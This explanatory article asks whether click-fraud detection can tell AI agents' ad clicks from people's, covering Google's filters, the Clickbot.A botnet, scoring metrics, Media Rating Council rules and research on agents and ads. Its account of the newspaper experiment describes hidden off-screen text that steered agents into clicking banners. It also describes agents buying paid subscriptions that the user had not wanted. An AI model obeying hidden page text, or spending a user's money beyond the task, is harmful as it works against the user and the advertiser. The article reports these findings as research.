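# Can click-fraud detection tell an AI agent's ad clicks from a person's?

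## Paid clicks, AI agents and what a website can record

In pay-per-click advertising on the web, the advertiser pays when a visitor clicks on an ad, not when the ad appears. A long-standing weakness of this model is that a likely customer's click looks much the same on the bill as an accidental click or one made by a program. Click fraud means clicking on ads with intent to take an advertiser's money or waste its budget. Companies that sell ads have long used filters to detect signs of automation.

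AI agents complicate that search. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, operates a web browser to carry out a person's task, deciding each step as it goes. Older automated visitors, called scripted bots, follow fixed instructions. An agent asked to compare accountants may click on an ad along the way, perhaps from the person's own computer. Whether a filter can tell that click from a human one depends first on what traces a click leaves and who can collect them.

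### The path of a paid click

*The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* gives the example of an accounting firm that offers up to $10 a click for its ad to appear when people search Google for "tax return". Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems, wrote the report to review Google's filters as part of the 2006 settlement of a lawsuit by advertisers. He wrote that Google ranked competing ads by multiplying each bid by a quality score, which rose with the share of viewers who clicked. The firm would usually pay less than its maximum, because Google charged the lowest price that would keep the ad in its position.

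When someone clicks a Google search ad, the browser directly opens the landing page (the page on the advertiser's site that the ad links to) while click trackers load in the background. Google's *About parallel tracking* explains that the browser previously went through Google's click tracker, and possibly those of outside measurement companies, before reaching the landing page. Google also adds a code called the Google Click Identifier, or GCLID, to the landing page's address. Google's *About auto-tagging* describes how an advertiser can use this code to connect a later purchase to the click that led to it.

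The firm pays Google. If the ad ran on a partner's website, the site's owner (the publisher) gets a share. Google's AdSense programme used to pay publishers per click, but at the end of 2023 it switched to paying them each time an ad is shown, according to *CPM vs CPC* (Nikolaou, 2025).

These payments create the two classic motives for click fraud. A publisher whose income depends on clicks can inflate them. A competitor can click on a rival's ad to use up its budget. If the accounting firm has a daily limit of $100, ten clicks at the full $10 exhaust it, and in Tuzhilin's simplified account the ad then disappears until the next day. The competitor's own ad moves up the page and may cost less because there is one fewer bidder.

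Advertisers care who clicked because they are paying for a chance at a conversion, which is a purchase or another action they want, such as a completed form. Tuzhilin regarded a purchase after a click as very good evidence that the click was valid. Putting a product in a shopping cart is weaker evidence, since a fraudster can do that too. A scripted bot that clicks all day will normally buy nothing, but an agent acting for a real customer might buy something, so an advertiser who knows only that a program made the click can't tell whether the money was wasted.

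### What each party can record

An ad seller that runs the page where the ad appears is best placed to observe the moments before the click. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results*, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) used an ordinary script to record 47 people's activity on Google results pages for product searches. They asked the participants to imagine that they wanted to buy the product and to click the item they would choose. For every event, the script logged the time, the cursor's position, the type of event (movement, scroll or click) and the page element involved.

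Across 2,776 results pages, the median visit lasted 20 seconds, and in 97.4% of cases the participant needed only one click. About 17.6% of the final clicks fell on ads. *AllSERP* (2026), an extension of the same dataset, reports a share of about 19%. This was a laboratory task with a time limit, so people at home may well behave differently. Still, a filter that has to judge an ad click from the results page alone may have about 20 seconds of movement and one click to work with. These figures don't show what Google itself collects on the page. According to Google's *About invalid traffic*, the company keeps its detection methods confidential so that fraudsters cannot work around them.

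A script in a display ad on somebody else's website can record less. Many sites put ads in a frame, a small separate page embedded in the larger one, as *AdSplit* (2012) describes. Under the browser rule explained in web.dev's *Same-origin policy*, a page may embed material from another site, but scripts on one side generally cannot read what is on the other. A script inside the ad's frame therefore receives the pointer's movements only while the pointer is over the ad. If a reader spends a minute on an article and then moves to the ad and clicks, the script records only the last few centimetres of the pointer's path.

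Outside measurement companies may get even less data. Google's *Parallel tracking*, an older technical guide for these companies, specifies that the background call to a tracker runs no scripts and loads no content. A tracker that relies on this call can log that a request arrived, its network address and its cookies (small pieces of data a site stores in the browser), but it cannot measure the pointer or the screen.

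An advertiser can record a visitor's activity only from the landing page onward. The firm's server log holds the visitor's network address, the time, the browser's description of itself and the GCLID. Scripts on the site can add scrolling, typing and pointer movements, and the firm knows whether the visitor became a client. It has no record of how the pointer approached the ad. Google, in turn, cannot follow the visitor on the advertiser's site unless the advertiser shares data from it, which Tuzhilin found many advertisers declined to do. He concluded that Google, advertisers and outside detection companies each lacked the complete set of data and could use only the methods their own data allowed.

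### Four families of signals

Timing covers how soon a visitor acts after a page loads, the gaps between actions and the length of the visit. Actions that are too fast or too regular can reveal a program. But Google points out that many analytics tools need a second click before they can calculate a visit's duration, so an advertiser's statistics may show zero seconds for a person who read the landing page carefully.

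The pointer path is the timed sequence of cursor positions leading up to a click. A tap on a phone doesn't produce one. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded the cursor at most once every 16 milliseconds, about as often as an ordinary screen refreshes. Half a second of movement therefore yields up to about 30 points, enough to calculate speed, curvature and hesitation. Researchers group such measurements with scrolling, typing and pausing as behavioural signals.

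A device fingerprint is the combination of browser and hardware properties that a page can read, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. Browsers also send a line of text, the user-agent string, that gives their name and version. Google's *Resources for advertisers* warns that this string is very easy to fake. Even a genuine string can name other browsers. The Educated Guesswork essay *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that Chrome's includes the names of Mozilla and Safari for compatibility. Servers can also examine the connection, including the encryption options the browser offers.

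Session or account history is what the same visitor did before and after the click, including searches, earlier clicks on the same ad and purchases. To link these events, a company needs an identifier that persists between them, such as a cookie, a login or a network address. Network addresses are the least reliable because hundreds or thousands of devices in a university or on a mobile network can share one.

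### How an AI agent browses

Suppose a user asks an agent to find someone to prepare a tax return. The agent's software sends the language model the instruction and a representation of the current page. The model replies with an action, such as scrolling down or clicking a particular link. The software carries out the action in the browser and sends the model the new state of the page, and this repeats until the task is finished. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) explain in *FP-Agent* that the software usually passes the actions to the browser through tools built for automation. Such a tool can click without anyone touching a mouse, and it may not move the cursor across the page first. The model also takes time to reply, so the pauses in a visit partly depend on how quickly it runs.

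Agents differ in how they read a web page. Some work mainly from screenshots, and Kang and colleagues place the computer-use agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in this group. Others, such as the open-source Browser Use, read the page's code, the structured text that a browser turns into the visible page. A few use the accessibility tree, a condensed description of the page's buttons, links and headings that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids.

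How an agent reads a page affects the traces it leaves. An agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll to find a link further down, much as a person would. One that reads the page's code may have that link in its input from the start, along with text that a human visitor would never see. A detector trained on agents of one design may therefore do poorly on agents of another.

For the old filters, where the browser runs matters more. A cloud agent uses a browser on its provider's servers. Its requests come from the provider's network, and some providers publish the IP addresses they use, so a website has a fair chance of recognising the agent. A local agent works in the user's own browser, either as an add-on, like Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, or built into the browser, like the agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas.

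A local agent visits websites through the user's own browser. The language model normally runs on the provider's servers, which send instructions to that browser, as Educated Guesswork explains. The website therefore logs the user's home or office IP address. If the agent works within the user's ordinary browsing session, as it must to buy something from the user's account, the browser also sends the user's cookies, which link the visit to the history the site has stored under them. Because the software runs on the user's machine, a script that reads the screen size, fonts and time zone gets the same values it would get if the user were clicking.

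Address, cookies and fingerprint usually identify the customer correctly, but they don't show whether a person or an agent chose the link. Wang and colleagues describe local agents as indistinguishable from humans by network address and user-agent string. There are exceptions. A user who normally browses in Safari and installs a separate agent browser will have a different fingerprint in it, and an agent that starts a fresh session without the user's cookies looks like a new visitor. Otherwise, detection has to rely on timing and movement, the signals for which a single ad click provides the least data.

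### Automated, invalid or fraudulent

A click is automated if a program made it. An invalid click is one that an advertising company decides not to count or charge for, and it need not be fraudulent, because fraud depends on intent. Google's *Invalid clicks* applies the term to clicks that "don't represent a genuine interest in your business", and its examples include accidental clicks, clicks by automated tools and manual clicks intended to raise an advertiser's costs.

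Whether a click is automated, invalid or fraudulent are separate questions. If a reader hits an ad by accident while reaching for a menu, the click is human and invalid, but not fraudulent. A rival accountant who clicks the firm's ad every morning is committing click fraud by hand. When an agent opens the ad while comparing prices for its user, the click is automated but not fraudulent, and whether the advertiser should pay for it depends on the industry's rules for automated traffic. If the same agent were instructed to drain the firm's budget, its clicks would be fraudulent, though they might look identical.

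Invalid clicks and fraudulent clicks were most common in different parts of Google's ad network. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) covers Mike Ryan's analysis of more than 550 million clicks on e-commerce ads in the last quarter of 2025. Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' sites, had the highest share of invalid clicks, while its search partners, the outside sites that carry its search ads, had the highest share of fraudulent ones.

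Intent is also the hardest of these things to establish. Tuzhilin imagined a person who looks at an ad, leaves, and soon clicks on it again to check that they missed nothing, without caring that the advertiser may pay twice. He thought no technical method could determine the purpose of some such clicks. Detectors of AI agents are meant only to establish whether a program was involved.

### How to score a detector

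Four measures describe how well a detector tells AI agents from people. In this invented example, 200 of a website's 1,000 visitors are AI agents, and a detector gives the following results.

| | Flagged as agent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Humans | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of agents that the detector flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Its usual name in research papers is recall. The false alarm rate is the share of humans that the detector wrongly flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged visitors that are agents, here 180 of 220, or about 82%. An advertiser who demanded a refund for every flagged visit would therefore be wrong in nearly one case in five.

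The F1 score combines precision and detection rate in a single number from 0 to 1. It is their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × 0.82 × 0.90 / (0.82 + 0.90) ≈ 0.86

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two figures. If the detector flagged everybody, its detection rate would be 100% and its precision 20%. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, but the F1 score is 0.33. The score leaves out the 760 people the detector correctly let through, so a reader cannot work out the false alarm rate from it. It also depends on the mix of visitors, because precision falls when agents are rarer, even if the detector works as before.

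## How Google filters invalid clicks

Google keeps its detection methods confidential, but it let Tuzhilin examine them for his 2006 report. The $90 million settlement required Google to give an independent expert access, according to ClickZ's *Google’s Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed ‘Reasonable’*. Tuzhilin visited Google three times, interviewed more than a dozen of its staff and read internal documents. Search Engine Watch's *The Abridged Version* described his report as the most comprehensive public look at the subject up to then.

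In the twenty years since, Google may have replaced the filters he saw, but his account still explains why the company came to rely on rules about timing and repetition, and what such rules can miss.

### Why the filters don't test for intent

In 2006 Google defined invalid clicks as clicks made by "prohibited means" and intended to inflate click counts. Tuzhilin objected that nobody can program a computer to apply this definition, because it depends on the clicker's purpose and a log records only what happened. Some clicks are easy to classify. If the visitor buys the product, the intent was good, and if a publisher clicks on ads on its own site, Google's terms forbid it whatever the reason. But for many other clicks, such as a shopper's second click on the same ad, validity depends on what the person intended.

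Google can treat the second click of a double click as invalid without knowing what the person meant by it. Some people double-click on ads out of habit, because older versions of Windows made them open programs that way. If two clicks on an ad are ten seconds apart, the visitor may have seen the advertiser's page, gone back and decided to look again. A quarter of a second is too short for anyone to change their mind about buying, so the extra click gives the advertiser nothing. Someone still has to decide how close together the clicks must be. Tuzhilin suggested less than a second as an example, though he was uncomfortable that a click's validity could depend on whether the limit was 0.5 seconds or 1.1.

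Google charged advertisers for the second click of a double click until March 2005. Alexander Tuzhilin, the independent expert who examined Google's filters in 2006, could not see why the change had taken so long. Engineers normally set the filters' thresholds without input from the business side. In this case, management discussed the revenue Google would lose, which was large enough to noticeably affect the company's results, so even the decision to treat a simple double click as invalid was partly a business one.

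Tuzhilin called such rules operational definitions, meaning that a click is invalid if a given procedure marks it. The procedure may be a rule written by an expert, as with double clicks, or a comparison with normal behavior. If people normally click on an ad 4 times a week and somebody clicks on it 100 times, the difference alone is reason to mark the clicks. The procedure may also be a classifier, a statistical model trained on past clicks that the company knows to be valid or invalid. In 2006 Google used classifiers only in a couple of minor cases. Tuzhilin thought it should build more, but its engineers doubted that this was feasible.

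### From filter to refund

Google checked clicks in several stages. It first discarded test clicks by its own employees and records too garbled to read. It then ran online filters, which could make only quick checks because they had to keep up with a constant flow of new clicks. Every filter examined every click, and Google removed the clicks marked as invalid after all the filters had run, before charging advertisers.

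Most of these filters were so simple that Tuzhilin at first felt certain they would miss many attacks. He came to think they worked reasonably well, mainly because most attacks were simple too. Part of his evidence was that the older filters had missed only 2–3% of the clicks marked by a filter Google had recently added. This could mean that few invalid clicks were left to find, or that the old and new filters looked for similar things and missed the same invalid clicks.

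After the filters had run, Google could take more time, using software to search the logs over longer periods and alert human investigators. An alert didn't cancel a charge, so engineers could let weaker evidence trigger it. In one attack, loosely coordinated clicks on a single advertiser's ads came from several network addresses. The filters missed these clicks, but they triggered an alert.

The investigators also followed up on complaints. If they could not tell whether clicks were valid, they credited the advertiser. A separate system warned or expelled publishers with suspicious traffic. After expelling a publisher, Google refunded advertisers for all clicks from that site over a certain period, including the valid ones.

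None of the automatic filters used data on whether the visitor later bought something, which is the best evidence that a click was worth paying for. Google had that data for only a fraction of clicks, and most purchases came well after the filters had to classify the click.

Tuzhilin tried to find out how often the filters were wrong, but Google had no detection rate or false alarm rate to show him. Calculating either would have required a sample of clicks whose validity was known for certain, which Google's staff thought extremely difficult to collect without bias. They offered indirect evidence instead, for example that refunds after complaints were tiny compared with the charges Google had already cancelled. That evidence is weak because advertisers complain only about the invalid clicks they notice. Tuzhilin judged Google's efforts "reasonable" but wrote that the evidence was not conclusive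 enough to satisfy him as a scientist.

### Four rules and a small click log

The double-click rule is the only filter that he described in detail, but the general kind of filter is well known. Granville (2007) wrote in *Click Fraud 2007* that simple features had once been enough to identify most bad clicks. His examples included sudden bursts, abnormal volumes on expensive keywords, an odd ratio of searches to clicks, and anonymous addresses in remote countries.

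This invented log covers a little over an hour of clicks on the accounting firm's ad. A filter would not have the last column.

| Time | Source | Later activity on the site | Who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:12.0 | A | Two more pages | A person |
| 09:00:12.3 | A | Same visit | The same person, double-clicking |
| 09:10:00 | B | None | A scripted bot |
| 09:17:45 | C | None | A person who read the page and left |
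| 09:25:00 | B | None | The scripted bot |
| 09:40:01 | B | None | The scripted bot |
| 09:55:00 | B | None | The scripted bot |
| 10:02:26 | D | One more page | An AI agent comparing fees for its user |
| 10:10:00 | B | None | The scripted bot |

Suppose a **repetition rule** removes any click made less than a second after another click on the same ad from the same source. It would remove only the click at 09:00:12.3.

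A **volume rule** might allow each source four clicks on the ad per day. Source B exceeds that at 10:10:00, and the filter can then remove all five of its clicks. The rule would miss the bot if the limit were ten. A limit of one would catch it, but would also remove clicks from a customer who came back in the afternoon to find the firm's phone number. If "source" means a network address, a limit of one would also remove the click of the second student at a university to look for an accountant that day.

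**Regular intervals** expose B sooner. Its clicks are 15 minutes apart, give or take a second, and people rarely click that regularly. If the filter looks for three gaps in a row that differ by no more than two seconds, it would flag B at 09:55:00, one click before B breaks the volume rule. But this rule needs at least four clicks from one source, and it fails if the bot's timing varies.

**A lack of later activity** is weaker evidence. B did nothing on the site after its clicks, but the log also shows no activity for C, a person who was reading. A filter could still combine inactivity with another sign, for example by setting a lower volume limit for sources that never do anything after they click.

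Together, the rules remove six of the nine clicks. At the full $10 a click, the firm pays $30 instead of $90. Of the three clicks it still pays for, two came from people and one from the AI agent.

### Clickbot.A and the limits of counting

The repetition, volume and interval rules all need more than one click from the same source. In 2006 somebody built a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control, that sent very few clicks from each source. *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A*, by Daswani and Stoppelman, who worked at Google, describes the company's investigation.

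By mid-June 2006, the clicking software Clickbot.A was running on more than 100,000 computers. Some of their owners had downloaded a program disguised as a game, which then fetched Clickbot.A. The software ran inside Internet Explorer, so its requests resembled those of an ordinary user. About every 15 minutes, an infected computer got a search term from the operator's server, opened a page of links and requested permission from the server to click on one. The server allowed each network address no more than 20 clicks in total.

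The operator made money by posing as the owner of small search engines that showed other companies' ads. Advertisers paid Google, Google paid a partner search engine, and the partner passed a share to the operator. The operator applied for many accounts and spread the clicks among them to keep the number on each account low.

Daswani and Stoppelman calculated an upper limit for the damage to Google. They assumed that one link in ten led to a page with Google ads, that the bot then clicked on a Google ad half the time, and that a click cost $0.50:

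100,000 computers × 20 clicks × 0.1 × 0.5 × $0.50 = $50,000

Under the same assumptions, the average infected computer clicked on at most about one Google ad during the whole attack (20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1). A rule that looks for repeated clicks from one source would therefore find almost none.

More generally, if a filter allows each source *k* clicks, then *n* sources can make *n* × *k* clicks without breaking the rule. Lowering *k* helps only up to a point, because ordinary people click too. An ad company can also add up clicks in other ways, such as by ad or by publisher. A hundred clicks on an ad that normally gets four will stand out even if they come from a hundred addresses. The fraudster can respond by spreading the clicks over more ads and accounts, but Daswani and Stoppelman pointed out that a more discreet attack earns less from any one search engine.

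Google marked all clicks that matched Clickbot.A's patterns as invalid. The paper does not describe those patterns or estimate how many of the botnet's clicks failed to match them. The investigators had far more evidence than a click log. A security researcher, Swa Frantzen, got into the operator's control panel, which had no password. The investigators also obtained the server's source code from a backup file on a public web server, and they used account numbers in the web requests to trace the chain of payments. Daswani and Stoppelman concluded that looking for anomalies in server logs was not enough to catch attacks this quiet. If an AI agent clicks on an ad on behalf of a genuine customer, there is no botnet server to find and nobody collecting a share of the proceeds.

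### What Google tells advertisers now

Google now describes its defences as a mix of automated filters, machine learning and manual reviews. If it identifies an invalid click before the end of the month, it removes the charge and returns the money to the campaign's budget. That makes it harder for a competitor to use up the accounting firm's budget, if Google catches the clicks in time. If Google identifies a click after billing, it gives a credit "where appropriate and possible".

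An advertiser who suspects that the filters missed invalid clicks can ask Google to investigate the past 60 days, and can send in server logs and the GCLID codes of particular clicks. Google will report any credits but won't reveal which clicks it judged invalid. Advertisers also complained about this lack of detail in 2006, when their reports generally gave only daily totals. Tuzhilin saw no full solution, because advertisers can't check their bills without knowing Google's rules, but publishing the rules would let fraudsters work around them.

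Google's policy on automated clicks doesn't make clear whether an AI agent's clicks are invalid. Its page on invalid traffic includes "non-human traffic", which it describes as clicks that bots and automated software generate to mimic how humans browse. Google's shorter definition lists clicks from "automated tools, bots, or other deceptive software". Neither page mentions AI agents. An agent is an automated tool, which suggests that its clicks are invalid. But both lists give examples of clicks without genuine interest in the business, and a person who sends an agent to compare accountants may well want to hire one. Such an agent also doesn't have to deceive anybody or imitate human browsing.

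On 12 November 2026 Google added an Invalid Traffic Overview Card to advertisers' accounts. Sharma (2026), who runs Google's ads privacy and safety division, wrote in *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* that businesses could now see the amount the company had saved them and the credits it had given. The help text quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Ads Invalid Traffic (IVT) Overview Card* describes a summary of the whole account for dates the advertiser selects. The savings are estimates, according to Osmundson (2026) in *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card*, and there are also reports for individual campaigns. Google's *About the Invalid Activity Credit Report* describes a more detailed report on refunds, with a table of credited clicks and amounts and campaign results recalculated to exclude them.

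These figures cover only the clicks that Google marked as invalid. They leave out invalid clicks that the filters missed, and they count a real customer's click as a saving if the filters wrongly removed it. Google tells advertisers that a rise in invalid clicks means its defences are protecting their budget. A rise could also mean that attacks have increased, or that the filters have become stricter and are removing more real customers' clicks.

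Sharma gave one performance figure, saying that Google had reduced advertisers' exposure to invalid leads by an average of 30% so far in 2026, but did not give the starting level. A lead is a potential customer's contact details, usually from a form on the advertiser's site, so the figure is not a detection rate for clicks. The Media Rating Council, an industry body, accredits parts of Google's filtering, with annual audits by an outside firm. But Google's policy page gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, and Tuzhilin could not get either figure in 2006.

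### One agent, one click

In the invented log, the agent's click at 10:02:26 passes all four rules. It is the only click from its source, so there are no repeated clicks to count or intervals to measure, and the agent opened another page afterwards. If the agent had read only the landing page and reported back to its user, the visit would have looked like C's. Even if its first click had failed, a retry might not trigger the double-click rule, because the agent would probably have to wait for the language model's next reply, which would usually take more than a second.

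An agent comparing accountants might open five ads from the same results page. Each firm would record one click, but Google would record all five and could notice the high ratio of clicks to searches, one of the signs on Granville's list. A person hiring an accountant might open five ads too, so a strict limit on that ratio would also filter out clicks from some careful human shoppers.

Cloud agents are more exposed to these filters than local agents because their clicks come from their provider's servers. An older version of Google's policy page listed "known invalid data-centre traffic" among its examples. If many people use the same service, their clicks may also share a small set of network addresses. A rule based on click volume could then mark those clicks even if each person's agent had clicked only once. A single click by a local agent would not stand out, because it comes from its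 owner's connection.

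## Whether agents click ads, and how the industry counts those clicks

The gaps in these filters matter to advertisers only if AI agents click ads. Two experiments from 2025 show that agents do, though how often depends heavily on the task and the code behind the ad. Both experiments used mock websites, so no advertiser paid for the clicks.

### Agents on a hotel site

Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, built a hotel-booking site with a banner ad, a sponsored listing and a grid of ordinary listings. They wrote ten tasks, such as "Book me the cheapest romantic holiday", and ran each task ten times with each of four agents. Three used the Browser Use software with different language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The fourth was OpenAI's Operator, a cloud agent that worked from screenshots. Stöckl and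 Nitu then replaced the banner's text with a picture of the text and a clickable button, and repeated the tasks.

The table gives the number of ad clicks in 100 runs. There are no figures for Operator with the picture banner.

| Agent | Text banner: clicks on banner | Text banner: clicks on sponsored listing | Picture banner: clicks on banner | Picture banner: clicks on sponsored listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
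| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | – | – |

These rates are far higher than people's usual click rates on ordinary banners, probably mainly because of the choice of tasks. The banner offered a romantic luxury break in Paris with a Valentine's discount, and nine of the ten tasks mentioned romance, Valentine's Day or Paris, so the ad was close to what the agent was looking for. But when the task asked for something cheap, the Browser Use agents picked a different hotel at €139 a night over the advertised one at €202 in at least 90% of runs.

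Words that matched the task had a strong effect even inside an image. Stöckl and Nitu added a Valentine's message to the sponsored listing's image and repeated the two Valentine's tasks. Operator, which had not chosen that hotel in any of its 20 earlier runs, now chose it in 12. Claude's count rose from zero to eight.

The three Browser Use agents clicked the text banner 147 times, and 136 of those clicks ended in a simulated booking. The ad could also influence an agent that didn't click on it. With the picture banner, Claude picked the advertised hotel from the ordinary grid 24 times, and each time it cited details from the banner in its reasons. An advertiser paying per click would not have been charged for those 24 choices.

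### Agents on a newspaper site

In a second experiment, agents ignored most of the banners on the page. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) tested the same four agents on a copy of the website of an Austrian newspaper, the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*. Several ads on the page led to the newspaper's subscription offers, including an "Order Now" strip fixed to the bottom of the screen and banners at the sides. The page header also had an ordinary "Subscribe" link.

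In 120 runs of tasks that could lead to a subscription, the three Browser Use agents clicked the strip 79 times and the header link 40 times. In the remaining run, Gemini typed the address of the subscription page. Operator used the header link in all 30 of its runs. No agent clicked a side banner.

Nitu and colleagues then removed the strip and changed the code of the side banners, which were pictures inside links. Drawing a button on the picture made no difference. When they put a real button, coded into the page, on top of the picture, Claude and GPT-4o each clicked on a banner in seven of ten runs and Gemini in five. Off-screen text that described the banner as clickable, which no person would see, led each of the three models to click in at least nine of ten runs. Operator, which didn't read the page's code, ignored the banners with buttons too.

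When both side banners had the same content and a real button, every banner click went to the left one. Nitu and colleagues concluded that the agents worked through the page from the top left and stopped at the first option that was good enough. The agents also rarely scrolled far. An agent's click may therefore show that its user wanted a subscription without showing any preference for the ad it clicked.

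A purchase can also be misleading. One task asked the agents to enter any prize draw they found, and the site's draw required a paid newspaper subscription. GPT-4o and Claude each bought a subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini did in seven, using fake card details supplied in the prompt. Nothing in the task suggested that the user wanted to read the newspaper. Tuzhilin treated a purchase as very good evidence of a valid click, but he was writing about people who spent their own money.

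### How thin the evidence is

The two experiments come from the same research group and use the same mock-website design and early-2025 models, which newer ones have replaced. Later studies are larger, but they measure what agents choose rather than which ads they click.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports randomised shopping tests in which a "Sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to choose a product. The tag lowered a 10% chance of selection to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position mattered far more. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the middle places in the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Advertisers often pay for such placement, and its benefit can outweigh the effect of the tag.

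*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) reports 113,472 trials on how sales claims such as "Only a few left in stock" sway a model's recommendation. The models read two product descriptions and answered "Left" or "Right", so there was no page to click on. Some companies now put ads in the results of the software tools that agents use, instead of on web pages. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef and Montazer, 2026) found such ads on 0.57% of the 101,363 publicly reachable tool connections it examined.

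The only test on real search ads is an informal one by Search Atlas, a company that sells marketing software. Its *Agentic Browsers* reports that the agent in the ChatGPT Atlas browser clicked on sponsored results "when prompted". This shows that the agent can click on a paid ad, but none of these studies measured how often agents do so without being told to.

### What the 2020 standard counts as invalid

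Whether anyone should pay for such a click depends partly on the rules of the Media Rating Council, which accredits parts of Google's filtering. The Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines invalid traffic as traffic that "does not meet certain quality or completeness criteria" or otherwise doesn't belong in the counts. The Council lists non-human traffic, such as that from bots and spiders (programs that crawl the web collecting pages), among the kinds that "may be deemed invalid".

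The Council divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect. Companies can find **general invalid traffic** with lists and other routine checks. It includes visits from ordinary crawlers, from data centres known to be a consistent source of invalid traffic, and from visitors whose user-agent string doesn't belong to a browser. **Sophisticated invalid traffic** takes advanced analysis, several kinds of evidence or a lot of human work to identify. It includes traffic from infected computers, like those in the Clickbot.A network, and from bots that pose as legitimate users. It also includes some human clicks, such as those from click farms, where organised groups of people click on ads.

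Every accredited measurement company must look for general invalid traffic and remove what it finds from the counts used for billing. The Council "strongly" encourages companies to look for sophisticated invalid traffic too, but does not require it.

If every non-human click is invalid, a click from an agent that identifies itself would count as general invalid traffic, because a company can recognise the agent from a list. So would a click from an unannounced cloud agent if its provider's data centre is on a list of invalid sources. A local agent uses its owner's browser and home connection, so its click would count as sophisticated invalid traffic if detected. A company that ran only the compulsory checks would probably count it as a person's click.

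But the standard can be read differently. Non-human traffic "may" be invalid, and the rule on data centres makes an exception for legitimate browsing on virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. A cloud agent's browser might well qualify. The Council's examples of automation on a device that isn't dedicated to it are infected or hijacked machines and automated activity that somebody rewards. An agent that the device's owner installed to find an accountant fits none of these examples. The Council wrote these rules before such agents were common, and it didn't have to decide whether a program could be a legitimate visitor.

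### The Council's new rules

The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (8 July 2026) lists how to distinguish "human-involved" exposure of agents to ads among the "grey-areas" in invalid traffic. The Council calls this "agentic validity". It doesn't specify how involved the human has to be, such as whether giving the agent a task is enough or the person has to see the ad. The Council separately lists undeclared crawlers and programs that mimic human behaviour as examples of invalid traffic that is becoming more complex.

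The July guidance explained how existing standards apply to AI without changing the rules, and for invalid traffic it referred readers to the 2020 text. At the time, the Council expected to complete its new AI standards in phases during 2026 and early 2027.

The schedule has since slipped. On 10 November the Council said it planned to publish a first draft for public comment in the first quarter of 2027, with a second phase by mid-year. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Council gave no reason for the later dates. The planned topics include "invalid traffic and validity". Since these will be drafts for comment, advertisers may wait even longer for a rule they can rely on.

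### Human attention or a buyer's interest

The argument for treating agent clicks as invalid is that advertisers pay for a chance to persuade a person, and when an agent opens the landing page, there may be nobody looking at it. The user might see one line about the advertiser in the agent's summary, or nothing at all. On this view, the advertiser shouldn't be charged for the click, just as it isn't charged for an accidental one.

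Search Atlas' *Managing Your Ads in a World of Agents* presents a stronger claim from the company's founder, Manick Bhan, that agent clicks use up an advertiser's budget with "zero conversion potential". Search Engine Land repeated the company's warning that businesses could pay for clicks that don't come from real prospects. Search Atlas sells software for managing ads, so it has a commercial interest in advertisers worrying about this.

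Bhan's "zero" is hard to reconcile with the hotel experiment, where most banner clicks led to a booking. But the argument from attention doesn't depend on it. An advertiser could accept that agents sometimes buy things and still object to paying the full price of a human click, especially if much of the ad's appeal lies in photographs or a familiar brand.

In AdExchanger's *Advertising’s Next Audience Isn’t Human*, Mark Zagorski, chief executive of the ad-measurement company DoubleVerify, argues that agents acting for consumers increasingly filter which brands those consumers consider. If an ad is meant to influence what somebody buys, it has to reach whoever draws up the shortlist, so he calls these agents "a legitimate, high-intent audience".

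Zagorski concedes that most of the bot traffic advertisers have tried to avoid is still a problem, whether it comes from fraud, unauthorised scraping (the bulk copying of web pages) or programs whose visits reveal little about what any consumer wants. His argument therefore also requires a way to tell agents acting for a customer from other bots. He wants agents to identify themselves and independent companies to verify them.

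DoubleVerify sells that kind of verification. MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* describes a service meant to filter out invalid agents so that advertisers can count ads served to valid ones. But DoubleVerify's own announcement listed sessions by the agents in ChatGPT Atlas and in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, under "general and sophisticated invalid traffic types", even though these are the kind of consumer products Zagorski's argument is about.

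An agent's click also doesn't necessarily reflect the user's interest. In the newspaper experiment, a line of hidden text made agents click almost every time on a banner they had ignored, even though the users' wishes hadn't changed. If advertisers paid for such clicks as a sign of high intent, website owners who earn money per click would have a reason to write hidden text for agents.

HUMAN Security, which sells fraud detection to advertisers and ad companies, currently treats agents as invalid traffic whether or not they declare that they are automated. In *Seeing Beyond the Headlines*, a post on the company's blog, Azad and Waters (2026) explain that it flags declared automation, "including every major agentic provider", as general invalid traffic, and undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic. They also warn advertisers not to equate automation with fraud, and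 write that agents are not yet a main driver of abuse compared with established methods. That remark is more credible because a company that sells protection has little to gain from playing down a threat.

This approach follows the 2020 categories closely and is easy to apply to agents that identify themselves, but it has no category for an agent acting for a real customer. If the ad company follows the same rule, a website paid per click earns nothing from the clicks of agents that identify themselves, so it has a reason to prefer agents that hide what they are.

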